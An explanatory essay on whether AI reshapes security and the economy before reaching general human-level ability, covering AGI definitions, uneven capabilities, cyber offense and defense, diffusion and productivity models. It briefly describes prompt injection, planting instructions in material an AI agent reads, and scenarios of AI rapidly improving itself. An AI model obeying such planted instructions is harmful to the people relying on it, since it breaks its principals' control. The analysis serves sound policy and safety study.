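# Whether AI will affect security and the economy before it reaches general human-level performance

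## What counts as general human-level AI and as a large effect

General human-level AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. AI might start to matter for economies and the security of states before AGI arrives, although much public discussion assumes it won't. Present AI systems have uneven abilities, a pattern researchers call "jagged", and a system that beats every expert at one important kind of work could change a lot while still failing at things most adults find easy. Whether such systems can do so, and on what scale, depends partly on facts about the world and partly on how one defines "human-level" and "large effect".

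### Definitions by ability, by work and by level

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, an overview by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The original definition therefore covered both economic and military uses. Later authors have narrowed it in different ways.

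Some define AGI by its range of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. Its test covers ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological account of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and different weights would change the 57%, but GPT-5 would fall short of 100% under any weights that count this ability. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict automation. A model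 could in principle do a lot of paid work without being able to store new long-term memories.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a similar measure without the single total. They would test a system on ten mental faculties and report, for each one, what share of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education it outperforms. Separate results show how uneven a system's abilities are, which a single total would not show. The method is only a proposal, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

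Others define AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is something one could count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Much valuable work is physical, and the bar is far higher if plumbing and nursing count than if only desk work does. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

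*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The performance levels are "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A narrow system can reach a high level. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman. A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions of AGI belong at about this level. They put OpenAI's definition two levels higher,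 at "Exceptional", so "AGI" can mean matching the median skilled adult or the top 1%, depending on the definition.

Verdicts on whether GPT-4 was AGI differed because researchers defined AGI differently, not because they disagreed about what the model could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI, because they could discuss almost anything, work in many languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues placed the same generation of models at the lowest level of their scale, on the grounds that being able to attempt everything is worth less if the answers are unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27%.

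Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, more systematically tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but failed under the ladder, the psychometric definition, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under the economic definition because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are less reliable than the general result that the answer depends on the definition.

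### Where the strongest models of late 2026 stand

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has put AGI two to three years away, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. It is hard to tell whether he and Brockman disagree about the models, because Brockman did not define the term.

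Some of the old gaps have closed or nearly closed. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its moves with no instructions in words. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This kind of learning is close to what the skill-based definitions describe, so that part of Aguilera Briones's verdict may already be out of date. It is less clear which score to credit to the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, which favours the higher score. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it.

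In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the "Competent" standard and judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. That still seems about right for the strongest models at the end of the year, though the gap has narrowed. Models seem further from meeting the economic definition. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, the best models still fail at most of them.

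### Definitions by effect

One can also leave the comparison with people aside and define AI by what it does to society. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was looking for the highest stakes it could find, and the bar is accordingly high. Since so loose a comparison leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version. AI qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

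- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, with AI at its centre, and becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

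Only the middle description comes close to AGI. A specialized system could meet the others. Karnofsky says that transformative AI might lack many human abilities if its effect came from a few fields in which it outperformed people. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments.

Recent work in mathematics shows how close current models are to this. In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and a computer verified the proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. The systems therefore do not yet work "unaided", and even an unaided proof would fall far short of an industrial revolution.

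A practical drawback of Karnofsky's threshold is that almost nothing in history has crossed it, probably not even electricity on its own. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed a graded scheme instead. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that once it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity meets this criterion because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and switching it off would kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also meet it because they permanently changed what great powers expect to lose by fighting each other.

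The levels depend on how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative" AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly to one domain, such as warfare or education. "Transformative" AI could do so across most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a pervasive rise in economic productivity. "Radically transformative" AI is the kind Karnofsky describes, with changes large enough to alter the long-run trends in measures of human welfare.

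Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give nuclear weapons as their example of the narrow level. Nuclear technology changed war and relations between states, even though it never spread through the economy as electric motors did. They thought that AI surveillance or swarms of armed drones might have a comparable effect through wider use of AI that already existed when they wrote.

The irreversibility test has weaknesses. The QWERTY keyboard, which the paper gives as an example of a technology that society cannot easily abandon, transformed very little, so a change must be important as well as lasting to count as transformative. A large effect can also be reversible. If AI-assisted attacks closed a country's hospitals for a month, most people would call that large even if every ward reopened afterwards. The definitions also refer to potential, so a technology can count as transformative before it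 has changed anything. When judging evidence, it is safer to look at what has already changed.

For security policy, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the term "AGI" and tracking specific abilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research without human involvement. It argues that a system can be a national security concern even if it falls short of "AGI" because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

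### Tasks, jobs and diffusion

Economists who study AI mostly look at tasks and jobs rather than at whether AI is "human-level". A task is one unit of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Under partial automation, AI does some of the tasks in a job or production process and people do the rest. This is normal as long as AI is much better at some tasks than others. Exposure is researchers' rating of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A bookkeeper with high exposure might lose the job, or keep it and take on more clients, so exposure should not be read as a forecast of lost jobs.

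Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations, and it can be slow. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often treat as one: a system with some ability exists, organisations build it into their products and routines, and then the effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power become large enough to measure. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. Software may spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, although the number of users is weak evidence about output.

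Effects on security depend less on widespread adoption than economic effects do. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous ability can have consequences before many people use it. A single capable group with a new means of attack may be enough to do serious damage, whereas a new factory machine shows up in national statistics only after thousands of owners have bought one.

### Three claims

The question of whether AI matters before it reaches general human-level performance contains three claims of very different strength:

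1. AI has some effect on security or the economy before that point.
2. It has a large effect on at least one domain, such as software or cyber defence.
3. It has a large effect on the economy as a whole, or on the security of states.

A trial showing that AI helps programmers work faster would be enough to establish the first claim but not the third, since programmers are a small part of any economy. The second claim is close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level, but does not require the change to be irreversible. The third corresponds to their middle level for the economy, but not for security, because a change in one domain can be enough to alter the security of states. Nuclear weapons, which are "narrow" in their terms, would satisfy the third claim, so its economic and security halves need separate evidence.

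All three also contain the word "before", so which effects count depends on how AGI is defined. If Brockman is right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, only effects that appeared by about September 2026 can count. On Hassabis's view, AGI has not arrived yet, so new effects can still count. On a strict reading of OpenAI's charter, that may remain true for a good while.

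## The argument from uneven abilities, and the objections to it

The case for expecting large effects before AGI starts from the unevenness of AI's abilities. In outline:

1. AI systems gain abilities unevenly, and become very good at some kinds of work well before they can manage others.
2. Some important outcomes in security and the economy depend on a few abilities, not on the whole human range.
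3. For at least some of those outcomes, the few abilities that matter may be among the ones that arrive early.
4. So those outcomes may change before AI reaches general human-level performance.

The conclusion is only that such changes are possible, and it leaves their size open. Unevenness alone is weak evidence for it, because AI could excel at mathematics for decades while the skills needed to run a port or win a war came last. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that important abilities come early, which needs separate support for each outcome. It also assumes that enough time will pass between the arrival of a narrow ability and AGI for someone to use the ability and for the results to show.

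### Why abilities arrive unevenly

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the observation that AI's abilities are uneven to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that high-level reasoning took computers surprisingly little computation while basic perception took a great deal. The word "jagged" came from a 2023 study of knowledge workers, which found little relation between how hard a task seemed to people and whether AI could do it.

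Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives some examples of uneven abilities. In 2024 the best models answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic later let its model Claude run a small office shop, Claude set prices and chatted with customers but passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Those models are old now, and Toner expects models to keep improving. But she argues that they will also keep failing at important things, and she gives four reasons.

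Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works very well for mathematics and code, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but poorly for business strategy, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right. Toner gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer using information about camps, reviews and friends' schedules. The task doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to say what the reward should be.

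How well AI can do a job also depends on how easily it can be given the context. A code base is already text, so a programmer can paste it into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to work with several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. Little of this is written down, and a system built to handle it at Georgetown would probably not work anywhere else.

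Uses of AI also differ in whether anyone is trying to make the AI fail. A chemist and her students want the model to help them. On the open web, some people will try to trick a customer-service agent, for example by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Military opponents have a strong incentive to do the same to each other's systems.

Toner's last reason is that some work is physical, though the boundary between physical and cognitive work is less clear than it sounds. Robots can already mix certain powders and liquids and measure the result, so parts of materials science suit automation. But her husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite fit and tries again. An experienced colleague could advise him by video, which would count as cognitive work by the usual definition, but the advice would draw on decades of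 handling equipment.

Finding flaws in software suits AI on most of these counts. An attack on a test system either works or fails, the code is text, and none of the work is physical. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn thinks cyber conflict may see some of AI's largest and earliest effects for much the same reason, because the field is digital and experiments and simulated contests easily generate training data. There is an adversary, but being fooled is worse for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose agent is fooled loses one attempt, while a fooled defensive agent may let the attacker in. Work on a hospital ward, by contrast, suits AI poorly on nearly all of Toner's counts.

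For the argument to hold, the unevenness has to last only until the early abilities have had their effects. Morris and colleagues expect it to endure but concede that it might be temporary, and some people think that AI will fill its own gaps once it can do AI research. Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things.

### A measure of jaggedness

Morris, who also led the 2023 paper on levels of AGI, proposes with her colleagues a way to put a number on the pattern. For each task, one subtracts the average human score μ from the model's score x and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result is a z-score: the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. One then clips it, so that anything beyond a limit C, for example 3, counts as C:

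z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Clipping stops one wildly superhuman result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

A J of 0 means a perfectly even profile, whether the model is equally good at everything or equally bad. The highest possible value is C.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual reasoning puzzles on grids, on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average.

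| Model | Maths score | Maths z′ | Puzzle score | Puzzle z′ | Mean z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its abilities are less uneven because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 in mathematics.

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two scores. It doesn't measure memory, planning or persuasion, and a third task could raise or lower it. J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from students who had qualified for a selective competition, and the puzzle baseline from a broader group. If both models would reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics against ordinary adults, J would be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one. The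 tests also limit how high a model can score. A flawless model would score 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so it would still have a J of 0.47, purely because of how people's scores are spread. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration and leave the measurement of real models to later work.

For the argument about early effects, a model's profile of abilities matters more than the index, because a model that is far better than people at writing sonnets can have the same J as one that is far better than people at breaking into power stations.

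### Why security might change before the economy

Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a certain kind of system in 5% of attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose instead that a much more reliable agent does each task in a job correctly 95% of the time. If the job consists of 20 tasks and all of them have to be right, the agent completes the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an unreliable system might be useful to attackers before it can replace many employees.

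The calculation overstates the attacker's chances. Attempts are rarely independent, since 50 copies of one model may all fail for the same reason, and a failed attempt can alert the target. The calculation also understates how useful the AI is to an employer, who can have a person check the work and send it back. Some legitimate work resembles the attacker's. A mathematician needs one correct proof and can throw away a thousand wrong ones, which may be part of why AI changed mathematics so early. The usefulness of an unreliable AI therefore depends on whether failures matter little and successes are easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for much hacking and some research, but not for most jobs.

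According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to secure every asset and entry point. AI can speed up much of an attack, such as scouting a target, finding a flaw and deceiving staff. Checking alerts and installing software fixes are harder to speed up, because they need coordination between teams and a careless fix can break a working system. The National Academies therefore expect AI to favour attackers in the near term.

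Defenders also gain from AI, and they have advantages of their own. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and they need to succeed only once. But a well-run network has several layers of defence, and an attacker has to get through all of them while the defender watches for intruders. Defenders also outnumber attackers. Lohn considers how AI might change each argument and finds the field too varied for a single answer, though he calls his assessments preliminary. The National Academies think that AI may strengthen defence over the longer term, given sustained investment.

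People who work in security disagree about how bad the interval will be. In March, Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos believed AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. Six months later, Johnson (2026) quoted experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* who think familiar security controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger. Both views could be right if the controls work but many organisations have not adopted them.

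A more serious difficulty is that a complex attack takes several skills. Morris and colleagues say that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyber operation usually combines reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. Retrying can compensate for low reliability at each stage of an attack. If an attack has five stages and an agent completes each one half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed, and 100 independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the agent cannot do one of the stages at all, retrying will not help.

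However, a person can do a stage that the AI can't. Toner expects "centaurs", or teams of people and AI, to matter for a long time because people can cover for AI's weak spots. The need for several skills is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a novice, or to an AI acting alone, than to a criminal gang or an intelligence service that already has most of them.

A rise in successful attacks would not by itself change the security of states. Lohn notes that many scholars regard the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible, though he adds that this view may undervalue espionage. He also notes that cyber operations played a somewhat limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three features of cyber operations that have mostly kept them from having strategic effects. He thinks AI will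 change all three, but unequally, and will raise the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by relieving the shortage of experts, which has been the tightest limit so far. If he is right about that limit, AI with expert skill in this one field could matter a great deal to states. The claim that attackers need only one success supports only the weaker conclusion that more attacks will get through.

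### The objection from a low floor

A system's capability floor is its level on the tasks it does worst. Morris and colleagues argue that a model whose floor is still "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, is unlikely to have significant effects on society, safety or employment, even if it is very strong in some areas. They reason that a brilliant mathematician with no memory and no ability to plan would get little done.

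The same paper says that highly jagged systems could transform society long before their floor reaches AGI. Both statements can be true if the necessary floor lies between "Emerging" and AGI. The paper also suggests that AI could replace workers in particular sectors before "Expert AGI", provided its floor across all skills is high enough, "perhaps at the 'Competent' level". On the 2023 ladder, "Competent AGI" is roughly where most definitions place AGI itself. If replacing workers takes a "Competent" floor, it will happen at about the same time as AGI by most definitions, and clearly before AGI only by a stricter one such as OpenAI's. The paper offers no data for either threshold, so they are best read as informed guesses.

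One reply is that people can make up for an AI system's weakest abilities. AlphaFold has no general abilities. A biologist chooses the protein and decides what to do with the result, and AlphaFold does the one step that used to be slow. Weak abilities would then change the kind of effect AI has more than the size of that effect. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that systems with very uneven abilities will tend to complement workers, because human skills stay valuable where AI is weak. They think a system with even abilities might change little until it became cheaper than people for the same quality of work, and then replace them quickly and wholesale.

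The objection still has some force where people are too few or too slow to do the work that AI can't. An AI system that finds a thousand software flaws overnight is of limited use to a company with two engineers to check them. In economic models, the engineers would be a weak link.

### The objection from speed

AGI may arrive so soon after the first useful AI systems that little changes beforehand. The research group Forethought calls this path the "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and an unprepared world suddenly faces systems far more capable than people. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts it with two other paths. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly long tasks, research speeds up, some people become very rich and many lose their jobs, all before the explosion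 begins. On the "epistemics first" path, AI is first built into how people find information and make decisions.

Forethought finds the case for the silent path weak, for three reasons:

- Existing systems already seem close to the kind that could power important changes.
- Technologies seldom advance in large jumps, so one should expect a period in which AI is good enough to change a lot but is not yet AGI.
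- Adoption can be slow and then feel sudden, once a product becomes good enough.

The claim that technologies advance without jumps rests on how often they have done so in the past, and a technology that speeds up its own development might be an exception. The claim about existing systems was a judgement when Forethought published it in December 2025. It looks stronger a year later, at least for mathematics, where VentureBeat reported that AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

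The AI Futures Project's 2025 paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* comes closer to the fast view. The group, which also wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, driven by AI companies' use of their own models. It expected the resulting growth to be smooth but extremely steep. In that case, narrow systems would be powerful for some time before AGI, but that period could be short.

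Effects on security depend less on wide adoption than effects on the economy do, so they can more easily occur within a short interval. The objection from speed is therefore strong against large early effects on the whole economy but much weaker against early effects on security.

Forethought argues that the order of events matters for anyone trying to prepare. If AGI arrives before AI has had large effects on the world, governments and institutions will be roughly the same as today's, and preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. If the economy changes first, different people may be in power by the time AGI arrives, and rules for human-level AI agents would be more urgent. Forethought also thinks funders and governments can partly choose the order by speeding up some uses of AI ahead of others. Toner draws a similar lesson from AI's uneven abilities. If these abilities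 improve at different rates, AI for attack might arrive years before AI for cyber defence or protection against disease. Toner therefore argues that people who want the defensive tools should push for them now instead of waiting for better AI, as they could if all abilities improved together.

### The objection from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the idea of a turning point is wrong. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from 2025, they argue that a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built useful products, trained their staff and reorganised their work, and laws and customs have adjusted. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and it was revolutionary because that growth continued. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if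 a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

They support this by distinguishing a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, or how far it can change its surroundings. People decide how much power a system gets. An AI might know enough to be an outstanding medical researcher, but it couldn't do the job unless society let it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't and won't do. They believe almost every occupation has similar obstacles.

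Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the argument from uneven abilities. They write that because AI's abilities are so uneven, people will probably feel its transformative effects "long before it is fully humanlike". But they reject the idea that crossing some threshold of capability sets off sudden change. They think the effects build up slowly over a long period, and that the date on which somebody declares AGI is an arbitrary point within it.

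However, slow diffusion allows a large economic effect before AGI only if AGI is also slow to arrive. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029, about when Hassabis expects it, and today's models take 20 years to spread through the economy, the fast end of the range for electricity in American factories. Most of the economic effects of today's models would then come after AGI, even though they didn't require AGI.

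Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is adopted slowly, based partly on evidence from institutions that make weighty decisions about individuals. Courts and insurers mostly use decades-old statistical methods, and one AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool and train people to use it, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot between patients without asking anyone, and many do. The reply is convincing about how fast use can spread but less so about output, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan may not treat any more patients.

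The AI Futures Project's point about bold users is stronger for security. It cares most about adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military, and these are few enough that AI could matter a great deal without spreading widely. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their essay does not cover military AI. Slow diffusion may even increase the danger. One gang with a new tool can attack thousands of targets, but each target has to protect itself, and Lohn points out that smaller organisations cannot afford large or highly skilled security teams. If new methods of attack spread in months and new defences take years, an early effect of AI will be to leave targets exposed in the meantime.

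### Security planning without waiting for AGI

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, argued for acting on present AI systems in a 2025 RAND paper subtitled "The Fierce Urgency of Now". He says some officials excuse their inaction on the grounds that AGI will change everything anyway. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he replies that AI is "spiky", advancing quickly in some areas and slowly in others, and that AGI will not come like the Messiah and sweep away everything before it. In his view, the revolution is continuous and has already reached the attack and defense of software. The paper concludes that the Department of Defense already recognizes the problem and now needs to act.

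He urges hurry because being first brings an advantage that is "significant but perishable". When a new model is much better at finding flaws, a country that uses it immediately can repair its own systems before others attack them. It could also plant backdoors in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. The advantage ends once everyone has a similar model.

Danzig illustrates the risk of waiting with an example from the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some American troops against anthrax. Part of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that no such vaccine was coming. The analogy is imperfect, because many AI researchers do think AGI is coming, and if it were a year away, waiting might be sensible. Danzig answers that a defence department that has hired experts, learned to absorb new models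 and built ties with the AI companies will be better prepared for whatever arrives next.

Other work at RAND takes AGI as its starting point. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about the problems AGI would pose. Yet his opening example was a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones, which could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence. Such a model would need only that one ability and could be hopeless at most other tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country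 to build it wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Tracking particular abilities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would at least avoid the argument over how to define AGI.

Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and co-hosted the interview, told Danzig that he had more often seen the opposite mistake. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, then predict that it might speed up some well-defined process by 30% over 18 months. Danzig saw this as part of the same problem, in which people ask how a new technology can help them do what they already do. His old law firm, for example, welcomed the personal computer as a fine word processor.

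Danzig disagrees most sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor over the value of a few months' lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a lead hardly matters between great powers, because models spread quickly from country to country and the benefits take decades to arrive. Danzig agrees that models spread quickly, but sees this as the reason to hurry. Who is right depends on the activity. A few months make little difference to a country reorganising its factories, but they can give a water company time to repair a flaw before somebody exploits it.

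## Economic models of partial automation

Economists estimate AI's effect on output by listing the economy's tasks, weighting each by its share of total spending, and calculating how much more the economy could produce if AI made some of them cheaper. When the savings are small, the gain is roughly each task's share of spending multiplied by its percentage cost saving, added up across tasks. When the savings are large, the gain also depends on how well cheap tasks can substitute for the ones people still do slowly, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how far this substitution can go.

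### Hulten's theorem

A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 implies that when AI makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by roughly the share of spending on those tasks times the average cost saving. For example, if an economy spends 5% of its money on processing invoices and AI makes that work 20% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 1% fewer resources (20% of 5%). If it puts the spare resources to work, it produces about 1% more.

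The rule has no term for how easily one task can replace another, and none is needed for small changes. People will move between tasks as prices change, but in an efficient economy an hour of work is already worth about the same everywhere, so moving a few hours gains almost nothing.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first released in 2024, applied the rule to the next ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

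- 0.199 is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI.
- 0.23 is the share of those tasks on which firms will find AI worth paying for.
- 0.144 is the average saving in the total cost of a task. Trials with workers suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks.

The product is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States', that comes to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. This is a lot of money, but an increase this small in annual growth would be almost impossible to detect in the statistics. The gain is small mainly because AI affects only 4.6% of the economy, which is the first two numbers multiplied together.

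### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two estimates side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
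| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure, the share of work within AI's range, makes the biggest difference. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that rated tasks by whether a language model could greatly cut the time they take. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated the abilities jobs require and put about 60% of American work and 68% of British work within AI's range. Changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's total to about 2%.

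The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that at the costs of the time, AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that using this number for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, as computing costs had been, the share rises to about 50% within ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%.

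Both papers based the cost saving on trials with workers. Acemoglu averaged two trials and excluded a third, in which programmers had gained 56%, because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, using the lowest plausible value of every input, to 1.24, using the highest, so the result depends largely on which studies are chosen.

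Three of Acemoglu's inputs have become more dated since 2024. The cost figure was already out of date, as Aghion and Bunel describe. The exposure ratings date from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work, and the trials tested the tools of that period. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, cites a January report in which Anthropic found people using Claude for 17.2% of tasks. The paper presents this figure as low, and a task can count towards it even if most people still do it by hand. But the figure covers only one company's model, and it is already close to the 20% that Acemoglu allowed for all AI over a decade.

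More recent estimates allow a rough check. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, that people used it for about 10% of the work within those tasks, and that it cut the cost of that work by roughly 30%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a gain of about 0.3% so far, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected by 2034. All three figures are uncertain, and the 10% is largely a judgement, but Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low unless adoption stalls. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is harder to judge because most of it depends on adoption that hasn't happened yet.

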